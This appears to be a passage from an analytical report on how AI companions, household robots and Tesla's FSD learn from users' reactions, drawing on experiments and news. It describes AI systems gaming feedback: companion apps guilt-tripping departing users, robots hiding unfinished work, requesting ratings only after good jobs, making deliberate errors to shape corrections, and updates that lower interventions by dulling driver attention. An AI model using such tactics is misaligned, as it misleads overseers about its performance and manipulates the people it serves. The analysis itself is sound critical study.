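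*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested how six companion apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, respond when a user tries to leave. A language model played the user and said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers recorded 200 replies from each app. Human coders sorted the manipulative replies into six types. Some implied that the user was hurting the companion by leaving, some pressed the user with questions, and some continued as if the user had not said goodbye.

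Such replies would help meet an engagement target, but the test does not show that training towards one produced them. A designer could have written them into a character's instructions, or the model could have learned them from the fiction and conversations in its training data. The assistant trained on "Love Reactions" learned to say goodbye too often, whereas training it to lengthen sessions would have discouraged goodbyes. Renewals and time spent are the natural things for a company that sells companionship to measure, so the pressure towards clinging farewells is likely to persist whatever first caused them.

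### From feeds and chatbots to robots

Feeds differ from robot fleets more in their number of users than in the number of reactions per user. Stray and colleagues' extension recorded 84 million reactions in six months, or about 9,000 per participant. If an owner rated every job by a household robot that did 20 a day, the robot would collect 3,600 labels in the same time. Few owners would do this, but a company could get fairly close to that number by counting complaints, interruptions and repeat requests. No robot company has anything like ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

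The size of a robot fleet limits how finely its behaviour can be tuned. By Zhou and colleagues' sample-size rule, two groups of 10,000 people are enough to detect a difference of 2 percentage points in a rate near 50%. Chai Research could fill both groups from one day's new users. A robot company would need 20,000 homes and could not replace them with new ones the next day.

Trying variants is also harder when they involve objects. A chatbot can easily write several replies and discard all but one, whereas a robot that tries several ways of lifting a glass will break some glasses. But a robot can vary what it says as easily as a chatbot can, and it can vary when it approaches someone or how long it lingers after a job almost as easily. A company could filter what its robots say with a reward model, as Chai Research did, without changing the policy that controls their arms. A robot's social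 behaviour could therefore drift much faster than its physical behaviour.

The most important difference is that a robot's work has a physical result someone can check, such as a clean plate. A feed optimized for watch time has no such result, and each minute watched counts in full, however the company obtained it. Flattering advice may turn out badly, but usually long after the user has pressed thumbs-up. Checking the plates helps only if the company acts on what it learns. OpenAI's expert testers were a check of this kind, and OpenAI released the update anyway.

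Physical checks also can't reverse changes in people. OpenAI restored its earlier model in a day, but on X, turning the algorithm off did not shift people's views back, apparently because they kept following the accounts it had led them to. Household habits may be similar. If a robot has led a family to rely on it to find their clothes, they still won't know where the clothes are after its old software is restored.

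## What people's reactions teach household and social robots

Companies building household robots have mostly described training them on recordings of people, not on how owners feel about the results. Owners' reactions could later be used as training labels, and a few experiments with social robots suggest what a fleet would learn from those reactions.

### What today's household robots learn from

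1X, a robot maker founded in Norway and now based in California, began taking orders for a home humanoid called NEO in October 2025. The launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), describes a robot that arrives able to open doors, fetch things and switch off lights, and that gains skills with each software update. It also talks and remembers past conversations so that it can adapt its replies.

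When NEO doesn't know a chore, the owner can book a "1X Expert", who guides the robot through it remotely. This completes the chore and helps NEO learn it. According to SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, the expert is a 1X employee in the United States who wears a virtual-reality headset and sees the home through two cameras in the robot's head. The owner has to approve the expert's access by voice or phone, and lights on the robot's head change colour during the session. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and lets owners mark rooms the robot must not enter.

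Such a session is useful for the expert's movements, which the robot can copy whether or not the owner liked the result. Neither account covers how 1X judges the jobs that NEO does alone, and those judgments will matter more as experts do less. In January 2026 the company introduced a model that generates a short video of how a task should look and then turns it into movements. The model learned largely from internet videos, so it doesn't depend on owners' approval either.

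Bernt Børnich, who runs 1X, has described a kind of social contract in which people who buy NEO in 2026 supply data from their homes. But SMARTmania reports that sharing is optional and that owners can stop 1X from using their data for training at any time. The robot still sends some sensor data to the company's servers when it needs help with a task, though 1X says it doesn't store that data. In an FAQ quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 1X says it does not sell the training data or use it to profile owners.

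That promise still allows NEO to adapt its behavior to the person, because its control policy could act on what its memory holds about the household even if nobody at 1X ever compiled a profile. 1X's legal documents are also less specific than its public answers. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers contact details, payments and use of the website, but doesn't mention the robot's cameras or microphones. Under its *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), customers see the terms of sale only when they buy, and those may contain firmer commitments.

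The fleet is still small. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* (2026) gives the factory's first-year capacity, but the earliest robots went to employees' homes. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that 1X plans to reach its first private customers by the end of the year, while Contrary Research's *1X*, an investor's profile of the company, describes initial consumer deployments as already under way. Neither gives the number of robots delivered.

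Figure, another Californian company, published results for its Helix 2.5 model in September 2026. Its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that had supplied no training data. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A comparison model scored 9%. Both models had the same training on the tasks, but only Helix 2.5 had first trained on Index, Figure's dataset of human behaviour. So the gain of 47 percentage points came from recordings of people, not from residents' feedback. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these are company figures without independent peer review.

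At this level of skill, even customers' ratings would probably reflect fairly well how well the robot does its task. A robot that leaves four beds in ten unmade can gain far more approval by making beds than by being pleasant, and its owner will usually notice an unmade bed. Once it makes 98% of beds properly, most of the variation in its ratings will come from other things, such as how noisy it was or what it said.

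### How the customer pays

1X's NEO costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent, so a subscriber will have paid the purchase price after about 40 months. Renting out robots gives a company a direct reason to measure renewals, because it loses income when a customer cancels. If it sells a robot outright, it keeps the money even if the owner stops using the robot, though the company still needs good reviews. 1X may require a minimum number of months, in which case the first renewals would show little about whether customers want to keep the robot.

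Renewals are poor labels for training individual movements. A robot that does ten jobs a day does about 300 between monthly payments, and the customer's decision doesn't show which of them mattered. Renewals are more useful for choosing among releases. Suppose 1X rented out 10,000 robots, half with each of two releases, and about 95% of customers renewed each month. By the sample-size rule of Zhou and colleagues, one month of renewals would be enough to detect a difference of about 1.2 percentage points. A difference that size is 60 of the 5,000 homes with each release, or about $30,000 a month, so the company would be able to compare the releases this way and would have a financial reason to do it.

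1X also has a financial incentive to reduce requests for its remote experts, because each session takes an employee's time. Requests will fall if NEO learns the chores, but also if owners find the sessions awkward and give up on those chores. A company that treated "no request for help" as a good outcome would reward both results.

Under a care contract, the person who lives with the robot is often not the one who pays. New York State's Office for the Aging, for example, has provided older residents with ElliQ, a talking tabletop companion made by Intuition Robotics. Such an agency presumably wants its clients to be healthier or less lonely, but conversations are much easier to measure than health or loneliness. If the contract depends on frequent use, the maker has much the same incentive as a subscription company, even though the user pays nothing.

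A contract could depend on health instead. Market Business News cites a 2025 review of 41 studies of robots used by older people, which found benefits for depression and quality of life, along with concerns about usability and safety. Measures of depression and quality of life are closer to what the agency wants, but they often rely on self-reports, which a talking companion can also influence.

### Three rewards for a talking robot in a shopping mall

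In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of how the choice of label changes a social robot. They put a small, childlike robot called Sota next to the floor maps on two floors of a Japanese shopping mall, where it had more than 1,400 encounters with the public over 12 days. Its main job was to give directions, but it could also chat, using a language model from the GPT-4 family.

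The robot had six speaking styles. It could speak slowly, at normal speed or fast, and its answers could be concise or detailed. The researchers tried three rewards, each of which was either 1 or 0:

- Rating: the visitor scored the conversation at least 6 out of 7 on a tablet.
- Goodbye: the conversation ended with a farewell or thanks.
- Two turns: after the robot's greeting, the visitor spoke, the robot answered and the visitor spoke again.

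Three of the researchers watched by camera and voted on whether each conversation met the goodbye or two-turn standard. For ratings, they required at least a 6 because visitors in their earlier studies had rated generously, and accepting a 5 would have counted most conversations as successes.

The robot chose its style by Thompson sampling, a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose success rates are unknown. For each style, the software keeps a number α, which goes up by 1 after a success, and a number β, which goes up by 1 after a failure. Before each conversation, it draws a random success rate for every style from that style's Beta(α, β) distribution, and the robot uses the style with the highest draw. The distribution has an average of α/(α + β) and narrows as evidence accumulates. The robot therefore uses styles with good records often but still occasionally tries those with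 little evidence.

The researchers ran the learning process separately for each reward, with 480 conversations for ratings, 480 for goodbyes and 467 for two turns. They planned to start by trying every style five times. The table shows each style's successes out of the number of times the robot used it.

| Speaking style | Rewarded for ratings | Rewarded for goodbyes | Rewarded for two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
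| Slow, concise | 18 of 44 (41%) | 32 of 96 (33%) | 118 of 198 (60%) |
| Slow, detailed | 19 of 39 (49%) | 0 of 9 | 2 of 8 |
| Normal, concise | 62 of 98 (63%) | 58 of 148 (39%) | 55 of 99 (56%) |
| Normal, detailed | 146 of 240 (61%) | 38 of 105 (36%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| Fast, concise | 6 of 16 (38%) | 44 of 114 (39%) | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| Fast, detailed | 24 of 43 (56%) | 0 of 8 | 70 of 117 (60%) |

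When the reward was a good rating, the robot spoke at normal speed in 70% of its conversations. When the reward was two turns of conversation, it mostly used slow, concise speech or fast, detailed speech, which succeeded almost equally often (59.6% and 59.8%). Fast, detailed speech never led to a proper goodbye. Song and colleagues suggest that long answers keep raising new topics, so the conversation never ends cleanly, while the novelty of fast, detailed speech may keep people listening. If so, a robot rewarded for holding people's attention would learn a style that people tend to walk away from without saying goodbye.

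Eight conversations are far too few to establish this. The robot got a goodbye in 36% of all conversations under that reward, and a style with a 36% chance of success would fail eight times in a row about 3% of the time. With six styles, one such run isn't very surprising.

The researchers also ran 450 conversations in which the software used the styles equally often instead of learning. Fast, detailed speech led to a goodbye in 35 of 74 of them, or 47%, the second-best result of the six styles. Most of these conversations took place on holidays, when the visitors were different, so Song and colleagues don't treat them as a fair baseline. But they do show that fast, detailed speech can lead to a goodbye.

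The learning method helps explain the difference. Fast, detailed speech failed in all five starting trials under the goodbye reward, so the software tried it only three more times in the next 450 conversations. A style that really succeeds 47% of the time has about a 4% chance of failing five times in a row, and a robot learning alone can then abandon it almost completely. A large fleet would be less likely to make this mistake because it would have far more than five starting trials.

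The results for slow, concise speech are more worrying because they don't depend on such small numbers. Visitors gave it good ratings in 41% of conversations when the robot was learning from ratings and 42% when the software spread the styles evenly. For normal, concise speech, the figure was 63% both times. The robot rewarded for two turns used slow, concise speech more than any other style, even though people liked it less.

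Even this might not happen elsewhere. On the evenly spread days, slow, concise speech was the worst style for keeping people talking, at 41%, and fast, concise speech earned both the best ratings and the most goodbyes. The experiment is convincing evidence that one robot with the same six options can behave differently under three reasonable measures of success, but much weaker evidence about which style goes with which measure. None of the three measures recorded whether visitors found the shop they were looking for.

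Song and colleagues also examined whether the best style depended on the situation. Normal, detailed speech, for example, seemed to earn better ratings from people on their own and to hold people less well in a crowd. Their three statistical models estimated 114 effects, of which ten were significant at about the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about six, so a robot that adjusted its style based on these results could easily be adjusting to noise.

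The researchers nevertheless want future robots to adapt much more. They suggest using people's emotional expressions, a memory of past interactions with each person, reinforcement learning for longer-term strategies, and measures of success such as repeat engagement. Each could make a robot more helpful, but together they would also let a policy tailor its behavior to each person and reward it for bringing that person back.

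Unlike the users of a household fleet, the visitors were strangers who mostly met the robot once, and the software could change only the speed and length of its speech. A home robot would have much longer to learn what works on its owner, but it would also have to work with an owner who had grown tired of it.

### Praise for a cute robot

People who train robots tend to give more praise than criticism. In an experiment by Knox and Stone, 17% of people kept giving positive feedback to a program that played Tetris terribly. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) later tested whether a cute face strengthens this tendency.

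A screen attached to a robot with an arm showed one of two faces. The cute face had larger eyes set lower down, like a baby's. Fourteen people each watched four recordings per face, in which the robot tried to pick up a soft toy and put it in the right place. Two of the four attempts succeeded or came close, and two clearly failed. As they watched, people pressed one key for praise and another for criticism.

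Participants rated the cute face cuter, at 4.0 out of 5 on average compared with 2.8 for the plain one. They gave the cute robot 2.65 times as much praise as criticism (about 73% praise), and the plain robot 1.71 times as much (about 63%). The difference between these ratios wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.061), even with a one-sided test, which is more lenient than a two-sided one. The result is only a reason to run a larger study.

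Even if the effect is real, a robot can't learn to have a cuter face if its designers have fixed it. But the face would change how well a fleet learns everything else. Suppose owners approve 60% of jobs done in a careful way and 40% of jobs done in a careless way. With filtered imitation, each round multiplies the odds of the careful way by 60/40, or 1.5. If the robot's face is so appealing that owners forgive half of the jobs they would have marked bad, approval rises to 80% for the careful way and 70% for the careless way. The multiplier falls to 80/70, or about 1.14, so the fleet learns to be careful more slowly even though owners seem happier.

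If the policy can move the robot's face, training can favour lowering its eyes or looking sorry when people are kinder to it afterwards, just as it can favour any other behaviour.

Eggers and colleagues also tried to correct for excess praise. Their software compares a person's feedback with the true reward for each action, and when someone praises too many bad actions, it randomly turns some of the praise into criticism. This helped in a simple simulated game, where the software had access to the true reward. But a company that could measure how well a home robot did each job wouldn't need the owner's praise.

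### Corrections that depend on the robot's record

An intervention looks harder to influence than praise, because a person has to make the effort to stop the robot. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how people decide when to intervene. Sixty people each watched a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes, and could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they wanted. If left alone, the arm would have placed 25% of the shapes correctly for half of the participants and 75% for the others. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them, but it followed a fixed plan.

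They also varied how legible the arm's motion was. A legible motion exaggerates its direction early on, so that an observer can tell where the arm is heading. This made no significant difference to how accurately people corrected it, but the arm's competence did:

| | Weak arm | Competent arm |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that people failed to correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Correct placements that people "corrected" anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

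The researchers had predicted the opposite, because they expected people to trust a competent robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people instead hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a weak one the benefit of the doubt.

However, the paper's figures are inconsistent. The weak arm would have misplaced 48 of its 64 shapes. If people missed 11.3% of those errors, about five would have gone uncorrected, along with about 16 correct placements. Errors would then make up about a quarter of everything people let pass, but the paper reports 4.1%. The figures nearly agree if the labels for the two arms are swapped throughout. There may be another explanation, but if the labels are the wrong way round, the original predictions were right and people overlook more of a competent robot's mistakes.

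In both readings, people's corrections depend on the robot's record as well as on what it is doing at that moment. A fleet that treats every uncorrected job as a good one would therefore be learning partly from its own reputation. The researchers suggest that designers consider having a competent robot make occasional, harmless mistakes on purpose, which might spare people needless corrections. The robot would then do slightly worse work in order to change people's feedback. If the labels are swapped, this would gain nothing, because competent robots already get few needless corrections.

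### Robots that seek attention

A robot rewarded for attention might pester people. *When Should Robots Intervene?* (Hriscu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared a robot that pestered people with a more restrained one. In a mock hospital storeroom, 32 people who did not work in hospitals each prepared trays for two imaginary patients. One version of the robot followed them closely, repeatedly offered help and asked them to look at it when they spoke. The other approached only when someone asked or seemed to need help. The researchers programmed both behaviours, so neither version learned anything.

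People rated the insistent robot more intrusive than the restrained one, at 2.88 out of 5 compared with 1.91. Yet 14 people preferred the insistent robot, 15 preferred the restrained one, and three had no preference. Some who liked the insistent robot said it felt like company in an unfamiliar place. Engagement scores were almost the same for both robots.

If a company used these reactions as training labels, the result would depend on which reaction it chose. The fleet would learn almost nothing on average from overall preference, but a policy that could recognize the 14 would learn to follow them around. Length of interaction would favour the restrained robot, since people spent an average of 342 seconds with it and 303 with the other. People also spoke to the restrained robot more, so optimizing for engagement doesn't always produce a pushier machine. But these were single sessions of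 about five minutes, and people may have taken longer with the restrained robot because they had less help.

Robots can also change how people teach them. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 papers on people teaching robots. In some of the experiments, the robot learned nothing, but scripted gazes and responses made it seem attentive, and people still adjusted their timing and exaggerated their demonstrations. A robot that appears to be learning can therefore get different feedback even if its performance hasn't improved.

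Researchers have also deliberately trained systems to influence people. In 2023 Hong, Levine and Dragan used offline reinforcement learning to teach software agents to work with human partners who were performing a task poorly. The training data recorded pairs of people working together but included no examples of one person successfully steering the other. The agents still learned to steer their partners towards better performance by combining and extending parts of what the people had done.

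Filtered imitation can mostly spread only what some robot in a fleet has already done, but an agent trained as in that study can assemble a new tactic from parts. A fleet with millions of stored episodes has many parts to work with. The influence in the study was helpful, though, and it improved the score the agents were trained to raise. The designers wanted the influence, as in the experiments where robots change how people drive or get them to reveal their goals. The mall robot is closer to what critics of fleets fear, since nobody told it to prefer a style that people disliked, but its influence was slight.

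### What a chore robot could learn

The table lists behaviours that customers' reactions might reward, though no one has reported a household fleet learning any of them. A robot that only does chores could learn to make its work look better than it is, but the more emotional tactics require speech, an expressive face or a long relationship.

| Behaviour | What the robot needs | When it pays off |
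|---|---|---|
| Hiding unfinished work | Arms | At the next rating |
| Asking for a rating only after good jobs | Control over when to ask | At the next rating |
| Staying near people who like company | Mobility and a way to recognize them | Within minutes |
| Looking sorry after a mistake | A face or body it can move expressively | Within seconds |
| Keeping a conversation going | Speech | Within seconds |
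| Putting things where owners have to ask for them | Arms, and usually speech | After weeks |
| Making a lonely owner feel needed | Speech and memory | After months |

The last two take effect too slowly for training on single episodes to reinforce them, so they would have to spread through the choice of which releases to deploy or through a training label that covers months.

Asking for ratings at the right moment is probably the easiest tactic to learn. Suppose a robot does 80% of its jobs well, and owners approve 95% of good jobs and 20% of bad ones. If it asks for a rating after every job, it gets 80% approval. If it can usually tell how a job went, and asks after 90% of the good jobs but only 10% of the bad ones, approval rises to 93%, even though the work is the same. The labels are as misleading as those from feedback gaming, though this isn't quite feedback gaming because the robot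 hasn't influenced anyone's opinion.

NEO and similar robots will have arms, speech and memory, so it matters a lot whether a single rating covers both chores and conversation. Suppose it does, and an owner approves of 90% of evenings when the kitchen is clean and 70% when it isn't, with a friendly chat adding 8 percentage points in either case. A robot that leaves the kitchen clean on 80% of evenings gets 86% approval without the chat and 94% with it. If it cleaned the kitchen every evening but never chatted, it would get only 90%. Teaching the robot to chat would therefore raise approval more than fixing every remaining fault in its cleaning, and chatting is much easier to learn.

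## Cars that learn from drivers' interventions

Supervised cars make up the largest fleet that collects people's reactions as it learns. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can drive a whole route, including lane changes and parking. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety submission to European regulators, classifies FSD as Level 2 automation, which leaves the driver responsible at all times.

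Tesla's fleet is far bigger than any group of household robots. ClubAlfa's *Tesla consegna 486.532 auto nel terzo trimestre, ma l'utile crolla del 43%* reports that FSD had 1.74 million paying users in the third quarter of 2026. By May, owners had driven more than 10 billion miles with the system on and were adding about 29 million a day, according to Agent009's *Tesla Logs 10 Billion Miles Using Full Service Driving*.

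In the experiment with the shape-placing robot arm, people's corrections depended partly on the arm's past performance. A driver's interventions also depend on how closely the driver is watching, which the car can affect.

### How Tesla uses clips and takeovers

Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* lists "Fleet Learning video clips" among the data its products collect. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a Tesla patent filed in 2019, describes how cars could choose which clips to send. If the driving network has trouble with tunnel exits, for example, engineers could train a small classifier on perhaps a hundred or a thousand examples and send it to the cars. The classifier takes the output of a middle layer of the network that already analyses the camera images, and scores how likely each image is to show a tunnel exit.

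If the score is high enough, the car checks other conditions, such as its location, the time since its last upload, or whether an automated driving feature was recently disengaged, and then uploads the clip. People annotate the clips, and engineers train a new network on them and send it to the fleet. The patent shows that Tesla considered using takeovers to find useful clips, but not that it does so today.

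Tesla also appears not to need video to measure how drivers use its system. IEEE Spectrum's *The Radical Scope of Tesla's Data Hoard* cites a researcher called Green, who says the cars log every trip and record when Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system, was on.

More recent evidence suggests that people label the driving itself. Reuters interviewed nine former data labelers for *Tesla's AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*, published in May 2026. Hundreds of workers in Utah watch clips from cars using FSD, label good and bad driving, and pass problems to engineers. Two of the former labelers had seen clips in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had failed to recognize pedestrians in a crosswalk.

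Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6* (2026) reproduces Tesla's release notes for a version of FSD from the same month. The notes describe a reinforcement learning stage that uses difficult examples from the fleet. Tesla added rewards for "better proactive safety" to improve how the car handles small animals. Those rewards seem to concern what happens on the road, as one would expect if fleets optimize tasks. The same version asks drivers to choose a reason after they take over, to "help Tesla improve Self-Driving".

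Tesla has not disclosed what it does with those answers, or whether it trains the car to reduce interventions. Engineers could use takeovers only to find difficult moments, then train the car to copy what the driver did. They could also give a lower reward to any drive that ended in a takeover. Or they could leave takeovers out of training and use the intervention rate to compare finished versions.

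The intervention rate is at least a public measure of progress. Electrek (2025) reports that Tesla promised version 13 would drive five to six times as many miles between necessary interventions as version 12.5. In data from volunteers, the distance grew by a factor of about 2.7, from 183 miles to 489. Electrek also says Tesla closely guards its official figures, so outsiders depend on the volunteers, who may not drive like other owners. For city driving alone, Fortune (2025) reports 40 miles between critical interventions, up from 21.

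### What the intervention rate leaves out

An intervention requires both an error and a driver who responds to it:

observed interventions = errors × the chance that the driver notices and acts

Suppose a car makes one error every 100 miles and its drivers catch 90% of its errors. Engineers test two updates. Update A reduces the error rate to 0.8 per 100 miles. Update B doesn't change the error rate, but it makes the car drive so smoothly that drivers relax and catch only 70% of the errors.

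| Per 100 miles | Current version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Chance that the driver notices and acts | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Observed interventions | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Errors that nobody corrects | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Update B has the lowest intervention rate, although the car itself is no safer than before. The car and driver together are probably more dangerous, because three times as many errors go uncorrected. A company that chose between the updates by intervention rate would release B.

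Tesla has enough data to make this mistake based on a very small difference. If interventions occur independently, the sample-size rule of Zhou and colleagues requires about 2.8 million miles per version to distinguish 0.70 from 0.72 interventions per 100 miles. The whole fleet drives enough miles to test both versions in about five hours. In practice the comparison would take longer, because some drivers take over much more readily than others, but it would still be far easier than for a company with 10,000 household robots.

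The relaxation in update B would probably take days or weeks to develop, so it would affect the choice among releases more than it would affect training on single clips. But training on individual takeovers could cause a related problem much sooner, even if the driver doesn't change.

Suppose the car swerves out of its lane as often as it drifts slowly towards a cyclist, and drivers catch 90% of the swerves but only 70% of the drifts. If engineers treat every moment without a takeover as good and use filtered imitation, which copies only the good examples, 10% of the swerves and 30% of the drifts remain after each round. With exact copying, 100 of each would fall to one swerve and nine drifts after two rounds, for the same amount of correct driving.

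This fleet has become much safer. But 90% of its remaining errors are the kind drivers are worse at catching, so the intervention rate now understates the errors more than it did at the start. Training the car to copy drivers' corrections has a weaker form of the same problem, because the car gets no correction for an error nobody noticed.

The formula also leaves out unnecessary takeovers. People take over because they're in a hurry, prefer another lane, or mistrust a maneuver that would have been fine. The word "necessary" in Tesla's measure is meant to exclude these cases, but someone has to decide which takeovers count as necessary. Electrek reports that in the volunteers' data, the distance between critical disengagements fell during 2025, from more than 500 miles across earlier updates of version 13.2 to 342 miles for the latest. The rate alone doesn't show whether the car became worse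 or its drivers became more cautious or chose harder routes.

An improvement to the car can outweigh a loss of driver attention. In the example, the current version leaves 0.10 errors uncorrected per 100 miles. If an update halves the errors, drivers must still catch 80% of them to keep the total that low. If it cuts the errors to a tenth, the total won't rise even if drivers catch none. So, if the errors are equally serious, lost attention is most dangerous after modest improvements, when the car is good enough to trust but still makes many mistakes.

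### Streaks and the cost of taking over

Drivers can also notice an error and choose not to intervene. In 2026 Tesla introduced an app that tracks how far a car has gone without an intervention and shows the driver's longest streak. Jalopnik's *Tesla Gamifies The Advanced Driver-Assistance Software It Wrongly Calls 'Full Self-Driving'* warns that streaks may lead owners to use the system where they shouldn't.

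One driver, David Moss, reached a streak of 25,000 miles in August. According to InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak*, a video he posted shows the car driving over a huge pothole and past a do-not-enter sign. According to SlashGear's *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved*, a streak ends even if the driver grabs the wheel in an emergency. Some drivers have found ways to stop the car without ending the streak, such as unbuckling the seat belt or pressing the park button while the car is moving.

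Drivers' efforts to protect a streak affect the data as well as safety. Someone who lets the car hit a pothole to keep a streak makes that drive look acceptable, and a workaround may not be recorded as an ordinary takeover. If 5% of drivers ignored every minor error to protect a streak, and nothing else changed, interventions for minor errors would fall by about 5%.

Streaks are the clearest case of engagement optimization in this fleet, but people designed them, and the driving policy did not learn to offer them. Tesla has a commercial reason to encourage use, since FSD costs $99 a month in the United States. According to ClubAlfa, Tesla sold more than 75% of the cars it delivered in North America that quarter with a subscription.

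### Evidence that drivers stop watching

The best evidence on complacency comes from studies that follow the same people as they get used to a system. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts. Ten drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed. The others drove a Range Rover that controlled only its speed. Cameras recorded what drivers did with their hands and whether they used a phone or the car's controls.

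After a month, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as they were at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. This is good evidence of a change over time, but it comes from ten people and an older system. Drivers with both hands off the wheel may still notice and react to an error, so the study doesn't measure how much the chance of an intervention fell.

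An earlier study of Tesla drivers, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), was more reassuring. Fridman, Brown and colleagues recorded 21 cars over about 323,000 miles, including 112,000 with Autopilot on. They examined 18,928 occasions when Autopilot was switched off and concluded that drivers remained fairly good at responding to difficult situations. Autopilot was much less capable then, and its frequent mistakes may have reminded drivers to pay attention. If so, drivers of a better system would get fewer reminders.

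Tesla argues that FSD doesn't make drivers complacent. It reports that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America followed a warning from the driver-monitoring system within the previous seven seconds. It also found 67% fewer signs of fatigue with FSD than in manual driving. In European tests, more than 90% of drivers checked a mirror, window or screen before the car crossed into another lane.

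Those European drivers were in Tesla's engineering cars, so they may have been more careful than ordinary owners. The other two figures depend on what the monitoring system can detect. If it identifies fatigue partly from how a person drives, it will tend to miss fatigue when the car is steering. It also gives no warning when a driver deceives the camera.

Crash data are more informative because they reflect the car and the driver together. By Tesla's figures, FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. If these figures are right and the comparison is fair, complacency has not cancelled out the system's benefits. But Tesla acknowledges that the figures don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or difficulty of the situation. Drivers also choose when to switch FSD on, so a person who uses it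 on clear afternoons and drives manually in storms would make it look safer than it is.

Reuters found that Tesla's comparisons of FSD with American drivers in general exaggerated FSD's advantage about threefold, because the company compared crashes severe enough to set off a Tesla's airbags with all crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. Tesla describes the comparison with manually driven Teslas as more direct and statistically valid.

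In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US transportation secretary to act on misuse of Tesla's Autopilot and FSD (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026). He cited 43 videos that NBC News had found of people who appeared to be asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla. Seventeen of the videos were from 2026.

According to Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*, some owners had put a folded banknote over the cabin camera or worn sunglasses to defeat it. Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that told drowsy drivers to stay focused while using FSD, because tired people might take it as a suggestion to switch the system on.

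The videos show that monitoring sometimes fails completely, but not how often drivers fall asleep at the wheel. Forty-three is a tiny number compared with 10 billion miles, but most people who fall asleep while driving don't film themselves, and a few of the videos could be staged. While a driver is asleep, they almost certainly won't intervene, so the intervention rate looks perfect.

Drivers' complacency shows a weakness in this kind of feedback, but it doesn't show that the fleet learned to exploit that weakness, since people relax around any machine that usually works. Showing that would require evidence that training or release selection favoured behaviour because it made drivers less attentive, and no one has published such evidence about Tesla. The company's executives may have influenced drivers' attention more directly. In November 2025 Elon Musk told shareholders that Tesla was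 almost comfortable with letting people text and drive, though Reuters found that it still hadn't allowed this six months later.

### Copying people's habits

A fleet can also learn bad behaviour by copying people, without influencing anyone. Rolling stops, in which a driver slows down at a stop sign but doesn't stop, are an obvious example of what it could learn this way, and Tesla's cars have made them. In early 2022 the company recalled 53,822 cars with a test version of FSD that could roll through intersections where every road has a stop sign. It removed the behaviour with a software update and said it knew of no resulting crashes.

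However, this case is often a poor example of a learned habit, because Tesla's engineers deliberately programmed the behaviour, which is common among human drivers. Tesla's recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, lists the conditions for it. The car had to be travelling below 5.6 miles per hour, with good visibility and no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. Every road into the intersection also had to have a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. The regulator treated the behaviour as a safety defect.

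Today's FSD could learn the same habit from examples. According to Fortune, Tesla replaced most of its hand-written driving rules with a single neural network in 2024, first in cities and then, at the end of September, on highways. Tesla says this network imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". Its behaviour at stop signs therefore depends on which examples the company chooses. If drivers roll through in 80% of the clips, a network that imitated them exactly would also roll through 80% of the time, unless engineers removed those clips or penalized the behaviour afterwards.

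Drivers' interventions wouldn't reliably correct this. Suppose 1% of drivers brake when the car rolls through a stop sign, while 3% impatiently press the accelerator when it stops fully. If Tesla counted both reactions against the car, training would slightly favour rolling through. The car would be giving drivers what they wanted, without manipulating anyone, but it would put people crossing the road at greater risk, and their reactions are not in the data.

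Speeding raises the same issue. Tesla has openly asked European regulators to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to match the surrounding traffic. It examined 708 random samples in which the car did so, and found that in 98% of the high-speed cases the car drove no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it. Matching other cars may be safer than obstructing them, but it also makes a local habit of speeding the car's standard for good driving.

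### The open US investigations

NHTSA had four active investigations into FSD and Autopilot in May 2026, according to Reuters. In one, NHTSA is examining whether the software changes in Tesla's 2023 recall of about two million cars did enough to keep Autopilot drivers attentive. Two others concern how FSD drives.

The agency opened the investigation into traffic violations in October 2025. It covers 2.9 million cars and followed more than 50 reports of violations and a series of crashes, according to Claims Journal. In some cases, cars failed to stop for red lights or turned into oncoming traffic. A driver may not have time to prevent such an error, or may realize that the car isn't going to stop only after it has entered the intersection.

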